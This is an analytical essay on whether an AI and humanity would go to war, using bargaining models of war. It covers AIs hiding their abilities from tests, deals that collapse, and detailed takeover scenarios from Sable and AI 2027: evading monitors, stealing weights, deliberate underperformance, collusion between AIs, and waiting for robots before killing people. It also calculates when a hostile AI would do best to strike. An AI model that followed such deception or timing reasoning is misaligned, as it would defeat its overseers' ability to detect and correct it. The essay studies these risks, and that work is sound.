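Powell doubts that misjudgement explains long wars, because after a few years of fighting each side usually has a good idea of what the other can do. If he is right, misjudgement explains why a campaign begins more convincingly than why it continues. *War Is in the Error Term* argues more broadly that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, so whether a particular dispute ends in war depends partly on chance. Goldstein's reasons can at most show that war between AI and humanity is more likely than war between two states.

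### The advantage of striking first

Even if both sides agree on the odds, a deal may not last when attacking first gives a large advantage. Suppose the AI has a 60 per cent chance of winning if it attacks by surprise, but only a 20 per cent chance if people cut off its data centres first. The AI will keep to a deal only if its share is more than 0.6 − *a*, and people will do so only if the AI's share is less than 0.2 + *h*, where *a* and *h* are what the AI and people would each lose by fighting. With *a* = *h* = 0.3, shares between 0.3 and 0.5 satisfy both. If *a* falls to 0.05, the AI wants at least 0.55 but people will concede at most 0.5, so no deal is safe from a surprise attack.

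Fearon thinks first-strike advantages are rarely large enough to rule out every deal between states. Even in July 1914, when European leaders had extreme ideas about the value of attacking first, they did not think this made war unavoidable. A contest between people and AI could be different, because both sides' best plans rely on surprise. People would want to disconnect every copy of the AI before any could escape, and the AI would want to act before people could shut it down.

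### A deal that one side will later break

The commitment problem can cause war even when both sides know the odds and neither gains from surprise. In a simple example with two rounds, each round has a prize worth 1. The AI depends on people in round one but may not by round two. A war in round one decides who gets both prizes. War in either round reduces people's payoff by 0.05. If the two sides are still at peace in round two, the AI proposes the terms, as the rising state does in Fearon's model, and people accept any offer at least as good for them as war.

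If the AI's chance of winning is 0.3 now, people who fight now can expect

2 × 0.7 − 0.05 = 1.35.

Suppose the AI's chance of winning a war will be 0.95 in round two. In round one, the most the AI can give people is the whole prize, worth 1. In round two, war would be worth 0.05 − 0.05 = 0 to people, so the AI can take everything. People therefore get at most 1 in total by waiting, and they do better by fighting in round one. If the AI's chance in round two will be only 0.5, war in that round is worth 0.5 − 0.05 = 0.45 to people, so they can get 1.45 by waiting.

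| AI's chance of winning now | AI's chance later | People's payoff from war now | Most people can get by waiting |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 1.35 | 1.00 |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.35 | 1.45 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.35 | 1.65 |
| 0.6 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 1.00 |

If *p*₁ is the AI's chance now and *p*₂ its chance later, people prefer war now when

2(1 − *p*₁) − *h* > 1 + (1 − *p*₂ − *h*), which simplifies to *p*₂ > 2*p*₁.

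People should fight in the first round if the AI's chance of winning will more than double by the second. This rule assumes that war would do people the same amount of harm in either round, and that fighting in the second round would still be worth at least zero to them.

The table shows why temporary dependence is dangerous. People have the strongest reason to attack an AI that is weak because it needs their power stations but will soon have its own. If an AI will always need people, its chance of winning might be 0.3 in both rounds, and people do best to leave it alone. If it never needed them, its chance might start at 0.6, and it would already be too late for an attack to be worthwhile.

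Both sides would do better than war if people received 1.4 over the two rounds and the AI received 0.6, since war gives people 1.35 and the AI 0.6 − *a*. But people can receive at most 1 in round one, so the AI would have to promise them 0.4 in round two. By then it could keep everything, so they have no reason to believe the promise. Fearon says a declining state in this position attacks because it fears the peace it would later have to accept, and not necessarily because it expects to be attacked.

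The doubling rule treats the two rounds as equally valuable, so it may make peace look too easy. The second round, after the AI becomes independent, could last much longer than the first. If the second round is worth nine times as much, people do better to fight whenever the AI's later chance of winning is more than one-ninth higher than its present chance. For example, if that chance would rise from 0.3 to 0.5, war now would give people 6.95 out of 10, and waiting would give them at most 5.45.

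The more people would lose by fighting early, the more reason they have to wait. If war would mean a loss of 0.4 for people now and 0.05 later, they would get 1.0 whether they fought now or waited until the AI's chance of winning was 0.95. A slightly larger loss from fighting now would make them wait. An AI could increase that loss with threats like those Shulman describes, or harmlessly, by becoming so useful to hospitals, banks and armies that shutting it down would hurt everyone.

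Powell finds that large, rapid shifts in power lie behind several kinds of war that scholars usually explain separately. Goldstein expects such shifts from AI because developers keep adding data and computing power, new abilities can appear suddenly, and AI may help improve itself. He cites Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor as an example of a state acting before a rival became too strong. Fearon is more cautious about how much fear of a rising rival explains by itself. German leaders in 1914 feared Russia's growing army, which made them more willing to risk a war, but they seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down.

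An AI might also become independent without gaining any new ability, once companies had installed enough robots. Cotra expects this much sooner than Lee does. A slower change would give both sides more chances to adjust their deal, though people would still end up worse off if the AI did not care about them.

### Why the AI would hide its strength

In the two-round example, people attack because they correctly expect the AI to be much stronger later. If they wrongly think its chance of winning will rise only to 0.5, they wait, and the AI can take the whole prize in round two. An AI that expects to become independent therefore has good reason to seem likely to need people for a long time.

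Mohseni works this out for an AI whose abilities people must judge by testing it. Suppose people would halt a very capable AI if they recognised it. Let *V* be the value to the AI of continuing and *η* the chance that a test exposes any deception. The AI gains by hiding its ability whenever it gives up less than (1 − *η*)*V* to do so. If tests expose 30 per cent of deceptions, the AI should hide its ability even if that means giving up almost 70 per cent of *V*. Mohseni finds that, if very capable AIs are not too common, all of them hide their ability, including those that care about people. People then learn very little from poor performance on a test, and discovering the deception does not prove that the AI is hostile.

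Mohseni concludes that people should not base the decision to halt an AI solely on how capable it is. This would remove some of the AI's motive to hide its abilities, but people would need another criterion, such as how much the AI still depends on them.

### Concessions that make the AI stronger

Some of the things an AI would ask for in a deal would shift power toward it. Goldstein's examples are a right to self-improvement and the removal of the AI's off switch. Granting even a little of either would make the AI somewhat stronger and better able to demand more. The same problem applies to the robots and factories that Shulman's AI wants.

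Fearon's example is the Soviet Union's demand for some tiny islands from Finland in 1939. Finland refused, partly because it feared Stalin would use them to press for more, and a costly war followed. Fearon finds that such concessions lead to war only when even the smallest possible one would suddenly and greatly change the odds of winning. This suggests that people should hand over control of industry in small steps if they hand it over at all. But an AI may not become self-sufficient gradually. The last human-run stage in making a vital part might be all that keeps the AI dependent, and automating that stage could suddenly change the odds.

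### Keeping a war limited

Goldstein also worries that a war between people and AI would be hard to contain. He models it as a game in which each side chooses between limited and total war. If both choose limited war, each gets a payoff of 0.4. If both choose total war, each gets 0.1. If only one chooses limited war, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. Each side should choose limited war only if it thinks the other is more than 50 per cent likely to do the same.

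States often find such limits without discussing them. Thomas Schelling called these focal points, lines that each side expects the other to recognise, such as a coastline or the difference between nuclear and conventional weapons. They work best when both sides have something similar to lose, so that each can answer the bombing of a city by bombing one of the other's. Goldstein thinks an AI may have no cities, civilians or prisoners, while its data centres may stand inside human cities.

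A dependent AI and people would both need electricity, so neither would want to destroy the power stations. Agreeing to spare them might be a first step in bargaining. The agreement would be lopsided, since people's best weapon is to disconnect data centres while leaving the rest of the grid running. Fearon doubts that a few rational states would fail to coordinate if they only had to reassure each other, since they could talk. An AI could talk to people too, but they might not believe it.

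### Goldstein's remedies

Goldstein suggests better tests of AI abilities, more research into how AI models work internally, and war games between people and AI. To reduce sudden shifts in power, he would limit how fast AI improves and how much AI can do to improve other AI. He would also encourage trade and make AI systems more like people, perhaps by giving them bodies or separating civilian AIs from military ones. He suggests giving AI its own territory, such as Antarctica, to create boundaries both sides could recognise. He thinks democratic institutions might also help, because democracies almost never fight one another. AIs could become citizens of existing countries or have their own democratic state.

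Some of these remedies conflict. A territory where AIs ran their own power stations and factories would be a clear boundary, but it would also be an AI headquarters of the kind Karnofsky describes. It would end the dependence that makes AIs cautious, so people might have reason to attack before the territory was ready. Antarctica would at least be slow to industrialise, and inspectors could see what arrived by ship.

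Better tests could also cause the war they are meant to prevent. If people expect the AI's chance of winning to rise to 0.5, and a good test shows that it will rise to 0.95, they should attack now. Powell describes a similar case from the 1930s, when Britain became more willing to fight Hitler as it grew more certain of what he wanted. In both cases the information is useful even though it leads to war. Goldstein wants to prevent war, but people in the example lose more by keeping a peace that leads to takeover than by fighting.

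Limiting the AI's growth avoids this difficulty. If its chance will rise from 0.3 to no more than 0.6, people have no reason to attack early. The AI might accept the limit willingly, because at 0.6 it can demand 0.65 in round two, which is more than the 0.6 − *a* it could expect from a war now. Fearon notes that rising states have sometimes accepted limits or compensated their rivals for the same reason. People would have to verify the limit, for instance by keeping human staff in chip factories and counting the robots that could replace them, but they would not have to trust the AI's intentions.

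### Contracts and property for AI

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Peter Salib and Goldstein propose changing the law to make peace more valuable. They consider moderately powerful AIs whose goals differ from people's. Under present law, a company owns such an AI and can switch it off or retrain it at will. If the AI's goals overlap with the company's by 40 per cent, the company does better to replace it with one whose goals overlap by 80 per cent. The AI therefore has a reason to resist, and its resistance gives the company and the government a stronger reason to act against it.

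Salib and Goldstein describe the result as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither attacked. Punishing the AI for bad behaviour would not help much, because it already expects people to switch it off. A right not to be switched off would not solve the problem either, because people could not credibly promise to respect it as AI improved, and the right would benefit the AI only at people's expense.

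They would instead let AIs make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies can. People might, for example, give an AI computing time in exchange for a cure for a disease. A single contract never to destroy each other would be useless, since nobody would be left to enforce it after a breach. Small deals are easier to enforce, and both sides lose the benefits of all future deals if they fight.

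Suppose trade is worth 0.1 a year to the AI and has a 95 per cent chance of continuing each year. Its expected value is

0.1 ÷ (1 − 0.95) = 2.

If a war would be worth 1.5 to the AI, it should keep trading as long as trade is worth more than that. If people's work becomes half as useful to it, trade is worth only 1, and the AI does better by going to war. Salib and Goldstein think people may stay useful for longer than many expect. Even an AI that was better at every job might leave some jobs to people so that it could spend its time on more valuable work. They do not claim that the benefits of trade would restrain every AI, and they set aside AIs powerful enough to need nothing from people.

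Mohseni accepts that people might keep some useful work but doubts that they would get enough for it. In his model, an AI that does not care about people gives them at most the fraction of its output that it would lose without them. Suppose people need 20 per cent of the world's resources to be as well off as they were before AI. If the AI can produce 90 per cent of its maximum output alone, it will give them no more than 10 per cent. Making the AI more capable does not change this share, because what it gains from people grows in proportion to what it could do alone. People could demand more if they could still damage the AI. For example, they could get up to 25 per cent if a conflict would make it lose another 15 per cent of its maximum output.

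Property rights could also shorten how long an AI depends on human industry. An AI with money could legally buy solar farms, repair robots and shares in chipmakers, without recruiting secret allies. Fearon's model suggests that people should worry as much about what the AI buys as about how much it earns. A law could let it own money and computing time but not power stations or robot factories. The AI might accept this if it valued the income, though it could also pay people to own those assets for it.

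### Who would enforce the deal

A court can enforce a contract only while the police are stronger than the parties. If the AI later became stronger than the state, it could ignore the court. Mohseni argues that the law could then bind the AI only if another AI enforced it or a restraint were built into the AI itself, and that people would depend on the enforcer's values or the restraint's quality. He therefore thinks people should set up any such arrangement while they can still halt the AI, since one made later will reflect the AI's greater power.

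*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI (2025)* suggests that AI agents might themselves serve as commitment devices, because people could build them to carry out an agreement under complicated conditions. But commitment devices make threats believable as well as promises, so they could also help an AI extort concessions. An AI that could prove it would cure a disease in return for a data centre might also be able to prove that it would retaliate if people switched a data centre off.

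### When neither side can prove its intentions

A hostile AI would make the same promises as a friendly one, so people learn little from the promises alone. In the two-round example, suppose the AI leaves people the whole prize in round one and promises them half of it in round two. If they think it will keep its word with probability *k*, waiting is worth 1 + 0.5*k*. War is worth 1.35, so waiting is better only if *k* is more than 0.7. People would need to be fairly sure of the AI's character, which they cannot observe. *Full-Stack Alignment (2025)* raises a related open question about how negotiators could guard against agents that falsely claim to have principles.

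The AI also has to trust people to keep their side of a bargain. Redwood Research's proposal to compensate early misaligned AIs for their help is meant for AIs that are still weak, so a small share should satisfy them. An AI with a 10 per cent chance of taking over, and costs of 0.05 if it tries, should accept any secure share above 0.05. But if it thinks people are only 25 per cent likely to pay, they must offer it more than 0.2. A company that had kept similar promises to earlier models could offer less. It would also help if an independent trustee held the payment, although the AI would have to believe that the trustee was real and not part of a test. An AI that could wait for robots would demand more than one that expected its developer to replace it soon.

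### More than two parties

All these calculations treat humanity and AI as single actors, but separate governments might not attack even when humanity as a whole would benefit. In the two-round example, fighting now gains people 0.4, before subtracting the war's 0.05 loss. If ten equal countries share the gain, each gets only 0.04, so none wants to bear the whole loss itself. Each might wait for another to attack, which makes an early war less likely but makes the AI more likely to reach independence.

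Competition among sellers also weakens people's bargaining position. Mohseni shows that if several identical groups can supply what the AI needs, they undercut one another until each gets no more than it would have had without a deal. Dozens of countries could sell an AI electricity, so none could charge much for it. A country that controlled the only source of advanced chips could charge a great deal, but it might keep the benefits for itself. A coalition of suppliers could do better for everyone else, as long as no member made a private deal.

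Several AIs might compete to hire people, which would raise pay, though never above what the work was worth. But a peace deal with one AI would not bind the others. Salib and Goldstein think many copies with identical goals could count as one party if they can coordinate, which would make a deal simpler. Different models would need separate deals, and developers would keep releasing new ones.

AIs that honoured a deal might also be outgrown by those that did not. In Mohseni's model, AIs multiply in proportion to the resources they keep, so one that leaves 20 per cent to people grows more slowly than one that leaves nothing. If people catch half of the cheats, they must confiscate at least 40 per cent of each caught cheat's resources to remove the advantage. This is harder if AIs do the inspecting, because cheats become less likely to be caught as they spread among the inspectors. Mohseni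 therefore recommends choosing inspectors from outside the group of AIs they watch.

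## Waiting for robots: the Sable and AI 2027 scenarios

An AI that can hide its aims has little reason to threaten the people who maintain it, because they are already doing what it needs. Two detailed stories from 2025 describe an AI that lets people build the machines that will replace them. They appear in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and in *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues. In both, the AI does not try to kill everyone until machines can do the work that keeps it running.

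### Sable

In the book, a company called Galvanic builds an AI called Sable, which remembers what it learns and thinks better the more chips it runs on. Galvanic runs it on 200,000 GPUs for sixteen hours to work on hard mathematics problems. A person would need about 14,000 years to think as many words, according to the extracts in AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which accompanies a video version of the story. During the run, Sable starts to think in a way that Galvanic's alarms do not detect, and it plans to escape the company's control. It could prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem, but chooses not to because a proof would attract too much attention.

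Galvanic plans to release only a weaker version of Sable, but Sable makes sure that this version shares its aims. The least supervised copies then find one another. The blogger Scott Alexander describes what happens next in his review on Astral Codex Ten. Some copies smuggle Sable's weights out of the company. Others steal cryptocurrency and rent servers, where they run a large, unmonitored Sable that coordinates the rest. Its human helpers include people who think Sable is their boyfriend and want to prove their love. With this money and help, Sable starts building automated robot factories and laboratories. It also sabotages rival AI companies and interferes with Galvanic's work so that the company's next models will be Sables too.

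Sable considers killing everyone with an engineered disease and decides against it, because the power would fail and nobody would maintain the data centres. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore accept the suicide objection for an AI at this stage. Sable also puts off making itself much more intelligent, since it does not yet know how to ensure that a cleverer successor would share its goals.

Instead it releases a disease that seems mild at first but later makes many people gravely ill. Governments and companies give Sable enormous computing power to search for cures, and they replace sick workers across the economy with barely monitored AI. The disease keeps changing, so people need new cures and more AI each time, and society only just holds together.

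Sable stops needing people when it has enough automated factories and robots to keep its power on, or when it invents nanotechnology that can do the same. By then it has also used its extra chips to work out how to improve itself safely. It either kills people directly or expands its industry until the waste heat kills them.

The disease is the part of this plan that fits worst with Sable's dependence on people. AI can take over a sick accountant's work at once, but it can't replace a sick power-line worker until somebody has built a suitable robot. If 10 per cent of grid workers fell ill and robots could do the work of only 2 per cent, the grid would be short of 8 per cent of its staff, with larger shortages in jobs that few people know how to do. Epidemiologists would also look for the source of the disease. An AI that waited for robots without making people ill would avoid both problems.

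Alexander similarly thinks people would hand the economy to AI because it made economic sense, so the story doesn't need the disease, the theft or the boyfriends. He also thinks the story relies on an unjustified assumption that more chips would make Sable leap ahead suddenly, which lets one AI become dangerous before anyone notices. He is comparing the book with *AI 2027*, which he helped write.

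In *One Extinction Scenario*, on the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares write that their scenario "isn't a prediction". They explain that each choice in such a story may look plausible, but the chance of any particular path soon becomes very low. In *Why did you pick this setup?* they say they set the story close to the present because that made it easier to write. They also sketch a slower alternative, in which companies build AI ever more deeply into the economy and patch problems as they come up, until one ordinary Tuesday the world passes the point at which coordinated AIs could cut people out if they tried.

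Their main claim is that many different paths lead to the same end. Having many paths makes disaster more likely only if they do not all rely on the same difficult step. Whichever path it takes, an AI that needs people has to avoid being stopped until its machines can replace them. The sudden leap matters less to the story, since AI in Context retold it with many separate copies that reason in words, much as today's models do.

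### AI 2027

Kokotajlo, Lifland and their co-authors based AI 2027 partly on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. The scenario follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. In one of its two endings, OpenBrain keeps racing and a misaligned AI, whose goals differ from those its developers intended, takes over.

In AI 2027, OpenBrain's model Agent-4 does much of the company's research by September 2027. Its individual copies do not mind being shut down, but as a group they want to survive and gain influence. Agent-4 does not try to escape, because if it obeys, OpenBrain will have it design its successor.

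| Date | What happens | What the AI still needs from people |
|---|---|---|
| October 2027 | A whistleblower reveals that Agent-4 may be working against OpenBrain. A committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using it. | All physical work, and permission to keep running |
| November 2027 | Agent-4 designs Agent-5 to serve Agent-4's interests. OpenBrain runs 400,000 copies. | The same |
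| December 2027 | Members of Congress, cabinet officials and military leaders start relying on Agent-5's advice. | The same |
| 2028 | OpenBrain releases Agent-5 to the public. America and China build industrial zones that AI manages, and by the end of the year the zones make a million robots a month. | Builders, mines, parts and existing factories |
| 2029 | The American and Chinese AIs arrange for a joint successor, Consensus-1, to replace them both. | Goods from a few small industries |
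| 2030 | Robot industry spreads into areas where people live. In the middle of the year, Consensus-1 kills nearly everyone. | Nothing |

In AI 2027, Agent-5 could plausibly attempt an open coup in December 2027, but people could probably still "pull the plug". Kokotajlo and Lifland explain that Agent-5 cares far more about reliability than speed. If it expects to spread through space afterwards, it loses almost nothing by waiting a few years, but it could lose everything in a failed coup.

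*AI 2027* calls this probably the last month in which people had any plausible chance of controlling their future. Yet the zones do not reach a million robots a month until a year later, so people lose control while AI still needs them for nearly all physical work. They could stop Agent-5 by refusing to work, but few want to, because Agent-5 is making them richer and giving their leaders good advice, and those who suspect it sound like cranks. AI's dependence on people gives them leverage only if they know they may need to use it, which is the scenario's strongest challenge to anyone who expects that dependence to protect them.

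Agent-5 gets its robots by warning the American military that China's AI is designing terrifying weapons. China's AI gives Beijing the same warning about America's. Both governments waive regulations in the new zones, and workers who have lost their jobs to AI move there for very high pay. Agent-5 directs them through smartphones and augmented-reality glasses, much as in Cotra's account of workers with earpieces. Most of the zones' output goes into building more factories.

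Consensus-1 then waits longer than most human plotters would. People have cures for most diseases and a generous income, and they grow more trusting with each quiet week. When Consensus-1 attacks with biological weapons, its drones hunt down the survivors in bunkers and submarines. RAND's researchers saw scattered survivors as a serious obstacle to extinction, but such survivors would be a much smaller obstacle for an AI that already had a worldwide robot army and its own industry.

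AI 2027 added a note in November 2025 saying its authors did not know exactly when human-level AI would arrive. When they published the scenario, they thought 2027 was the single most likely year, but their median forecasts were somewhat later. They had also allowed that the main rise in ability, from doing most of a research engineer's job to beating all humans at everything, could go up to five times slower or faster than in the story. That rise takes about a year in the story, so at the slowest pace it would take about five. The slower pace would give researchers much longer to catch Agent-4 before it could design a successor, but it would not by itself change how quickly factories could build robots once a superintelligence was directing them.

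### The army that stops obeying

In the version of waiting that Shulman described to Patel, an AI that has hacked its own monitoring can let people build chip factories, robots and largely automated armies, so it needs no disease or secret factories. People might build the whole force within a few months. The takeover may then consist of the machines ignoring a commander's order. People could do little about it, because the machines would dwarf everything they still controlled directly.

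Governments might take this risk because they distrust one another. Shulman thinks a country that was a year or two ahead could put off building a dangerous robot army. If its rivals were close behind, it might decide it had to build one first. In Wiblin and Harris (2024), *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*, a country that stays out of the robot boom faces rivals whose economies grow to 10, then 100, then 1,000 times the size of its own. A ban on robot soldiers would not remove the danger, because AI would also run the factories that could make them.

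Patel hoped that nobody would be naive enough to give one AI access to every robot. Shulman replied that separate controllers would not help if subverted AIs had designed all of them with hidden weaknesses. Patel then recalled that Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, once revealed that he had built himself secret access to Unix machines. The example makes hidden access more plausible, but it involves one programmer and one system. The AI in Shulman's scenario would have to compromise equipment from many companies and rival states, and keep it compromised for years. People could make this much harder with simple mechanical switches, or by keeping the robots' power supply under human control.

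### How fast robots could multiply

One way to estimate robot growth is to calculate how soon a robot pays for itself. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) puts the price of the best humanoids at about $100,000. A robot that can work almost nonstop works about five times as many hours as a full-time employee. On these assumptions, it would earn a return of 200 per cent a year and pay for itself in under six months. If the owner spent all that income on more robots, their number would double about every four months, ignoring repairs and running costs.

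That is a financial estimate, and factory capacity also limits how many robots can be made. The return would also fall as robots became common and their work became cheaper. Shulman therefore treats the financial and physical rates separately. In Patel's 2023 *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*, Shulman bases his physical estimate on the car industry, which makes more than 60 million vehicles a year. If it switched to robots and made the same total weight of machinery as it does now, it could produce about a billion human-sized robots a year.

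After that, the robots and factories would have to reproduce themselves. A company now spreads the cost of a factory over about ten years of output. For industry to double in a year, the company would have to recover most of that cost within the year, which Shulman estimates would make the capital cost of each robot about ten times higher. He thinks mass production, better designs and eliminating wages could cut costs by about as much, so he expects the number of robots to double in less than a year at first, and later in months. His estimate is sensitive to the size of these savings. If costs fell threefold instead of tenfold, each robot would cost about three times as much as he assumes.

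Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate how fast a robot economy could grow by comparing a car factory's weight with its yearly output. Tesla's Shanghai plant makes about 750,000 cars a year, which at roughly two tons each comes to 1.5 million tons, and the building probably weighs well under a million tons. A fully robotic economy might therefore reproduce itself in less than a year. In the scenario, it would double in about a year on its own, and faster while it could buy or take over what people had already built. But the comparison leaves out the mines, steelworks, battery plants and chip factories that supply the plant, and a car is much simpler to make than the factory that assembles it.

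Living things reproduce much faster. Duckweed can double its mass in under two days, and fruit flies can have hundreds of offspring in a few weeks. This shows that physics allows rapid copying, but nobody knows how to build an industry that grows like duckweed. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* does not confidently claim that the economy could grow this fast, and notes that industrial growth, unlike the reproduction of fruit flies, can require planning permission.

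Suppose the starting stock is 50,000 robots, roughly the number of humanoids that factories have made since the start of 2025. If the stock doubles every *D* years, the time it takes to reach 100 million is

*D* × log₂(100,000,000 ÷ 50,000) ≈ 11 × *D*.

That takes 11 years if the stock doubles every year, and five and a half if it doubles every six months. Starting from late 2026, the stock would reach 100 million robots in 2037 or 2032. The table shows the same calculation for larger starting stocks.

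| Starting stock | Doubling every year | Doubling every six months |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 50,000 | 11.0 years | 5.5 years |
| 1 million | 6.6 years | 3.3 years |
| 12 million | 3.1 years | 1.5 years |

The last row is one year's output at the rate that *AI 2027* gives for the end of 2028. Most of the waiting comes from the small starting stock. After five yearly doublings, 50,000 robots would become only 1.6 million. An AI would therefore gain more at first by getting people to convert existing factories than by having robots build robots. The converted car industry that Shulman describes could make 100 million robots in about five weeks.

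Converting the factories would be the hard part. American industry took several years to switch to military production in the Second World War. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that superintelligent planners could convert factories about five times faster, cutting three years to about seven months. But the supply of precision gears for humanoid joints would be harder to overcome, since today's makers could supply enough for only about half a million robots a year. A billion robots would need 2,000 times as many gears, unless the AI designed robots that didn't use them.

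Breakdowns raise the target further. For the stock to double in a year, each working robot would have to account for about 0.7 new ones a year if robots never failed, 1.7 if they lasted a year on average, and 6.7 if they lasted two months. Lee's doubts about reliability therefore apply to AI 2027 as well, although it assumes that superintelligent engineers would solve the problem.

Construction could also be slow. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* explains that sceptics expect factory building times and regulations to spread the change over decades. Shulman told Wiblin and Harris that people already make vastly more than their ancestors did, because the number of builders has grown along with the amount they build. He accepts that places like New York and San Francisco restrict building severely, but points out that China and Dubai put up whole cities very quickly. This answers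 the objection about regulations better than the one about building times, since chip factories take years to build even where governments want them. If the supply of an essential part doubled only every four years and the AI could find no substitute, 11 doublings would take 44 years.

### What can go wrong while the AI waits

Each extra year gives people another chance to catch the AI, retrain it or replace it. The table shows the chance that the AI avoids all three for the whole wait if the risk is the same every year. The shortest wait comes from AI 2027 and runs from the October 2027 leak to the killing. The other two come from the robot calculation above.

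| Yearly chance that something stops the AI | 2.75 years | 5.5 years | 11 years |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5% | 87% | 75% | 57% |
| 10% | 75% | 56% | 31% |
| 20% | 54% | 29% | 9% |
| 50% | 15% | 2% | 0.05% |

Suppose the AI would have a 90 per cent chance of winning once it had its robots. At a yearly risk of 10 per cent, its chance of success is about 50 per cent if it waits five and a half years and 28 per cent if it waits eleven. If its chance of winning today were 40 per cent, it should wait if the robots would take five and a half years, but act now if they would take eleven. But an AI that still needs human power crews probably has a much smaller chance today. If that chance is 5 per cent, waiting is better in every case in the table except the two longer waits at a yearly risk of 50 per cent.

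The yearly risk depends partly on how well people can inspect an AI. In AI 2027, researchers notice that Agent-4 does better at some safety research when they add random noise to its workings, as if it had been underperforming on purpose. Tests of its internal activity also suggest that it often thinks about deception and takeover, but these tests give false alarms, so the company's leaders can dismiss the results. Shulman is fairly optimistic that people could build a working lie detector for AI, because ordinary training does not shape a model's inner workings to resist inspection.

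Good behaviour is much weaker evidence of loyalty if an AI may be waiting for robots, because such an AI will behave well for as long as people can retrain it. Shulman compares the problem to King Lear, who gave his kingdom to the daughters who flattered him and found out what they were like only when he could no longer take it back.

Developers might replace the AI long before the robots are ready. If a company released a new generation each year, an AI with a plan lasting five and a half years would have to pass on its goals about five times. If each handover had a 95 per cent chance of success, the goals would have a 77 per cent chance of surviving all five. At 70 per cent per handover, that chance falls to 17 per cent. Agent-4 avoids this problem by designing its own successor and holding back research that might lead to a replacement it does not control.

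Both scenarios therefore assume that the AI can solve the problem of giving a more capable AI the intended goals, which its developers have not solved. This is plausible for Agent-4, since it has 300,000 copies working at 60 times human speed. Solving this problem is also a risk for the AI, because people could use the same discovery to make the successor serve them. Agent-4 tries to prevent this by explaining its research as confusingly as possible.

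Rival AIs are another danger. In AI 2027, DeepCent's AI realises what Agent-5 is doing because it would do the same. The two agree to support each other against people. They design Consensus-1 to pursue a compromise between their goals, and each country then replaces its old AI with the new one. This would ease the commitment problem in Fearon's model, since neither AI has to trust the other to keep its word later. If one side cheated when the replacement was 30 per cent complete, it would have to fight Consensus-1 in that part of its own infrastructure.

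The rival could make a deal with people instead. In the other ending of *AI 2027*, a safer American AI gets the weaker Chinese one to cooperate by promising it resources in deep space. Agent-5 succeeds partly because people never find out that the rival could expose it. With five or six rivals instead of one, Agent-5 would need all of them to stay silent.

A public slowdown is the most direct threat to an AI that is waiting for robots, and AI 2027 comes close to one. After the leak in October 2027, 20 per cent of Americans name AI as the country's biggest problem, and foreign leaders demand a pause. China later offers large concessions in return for a treaty. The committee votes 6–4 against stopping, so two changed votes would have reversed the result. In the other ending, OpenBrain brings in outside researchers and switches to a design whose reasoning people can read, and they catch misaligned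 models as they appear.

But a pause in training new models would not necessarily hurt an AI that is already in use. It could even help the AI, because companies would go on making robots while nobody built a model to replace it. To stop a patient AI, people would have to use the time to examine it or to keep it away from industry. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly write in *If the story started later, would the world be better prepared?* that extra time matters only if humanity changes course. They think tighter security at laboratories and on computer networks would do little against a superintelligence, which might buy robots and build its own laboratory. They say people can realistically stop it only before anyone creates it, which is too pessimistic for an AI that still needs the public grid.

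### AIs that would not wait

Shulman expects different AIs to prefer to act at different times, since some face replacement or exposure sooner than others. An AI might also act early because a rival AI is about to take control, because people who fear its future strength are preparing to attack first, or because it overrates its chances. In each case it would still need human industry, so it would have to rely on threats and offers, or on a small site with its own power supply.

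If there are many hostile AIs, the least patient one determines when the first attack happens. If there are ten, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of acting before the robots are ready, there is a 65 per cent chance that at least one will. A failed attempt would put people on guard against the others, so a patient AI would have good reason to stop a reckless one, or even to report it. Reporting it would also make people trust the patient AI more.
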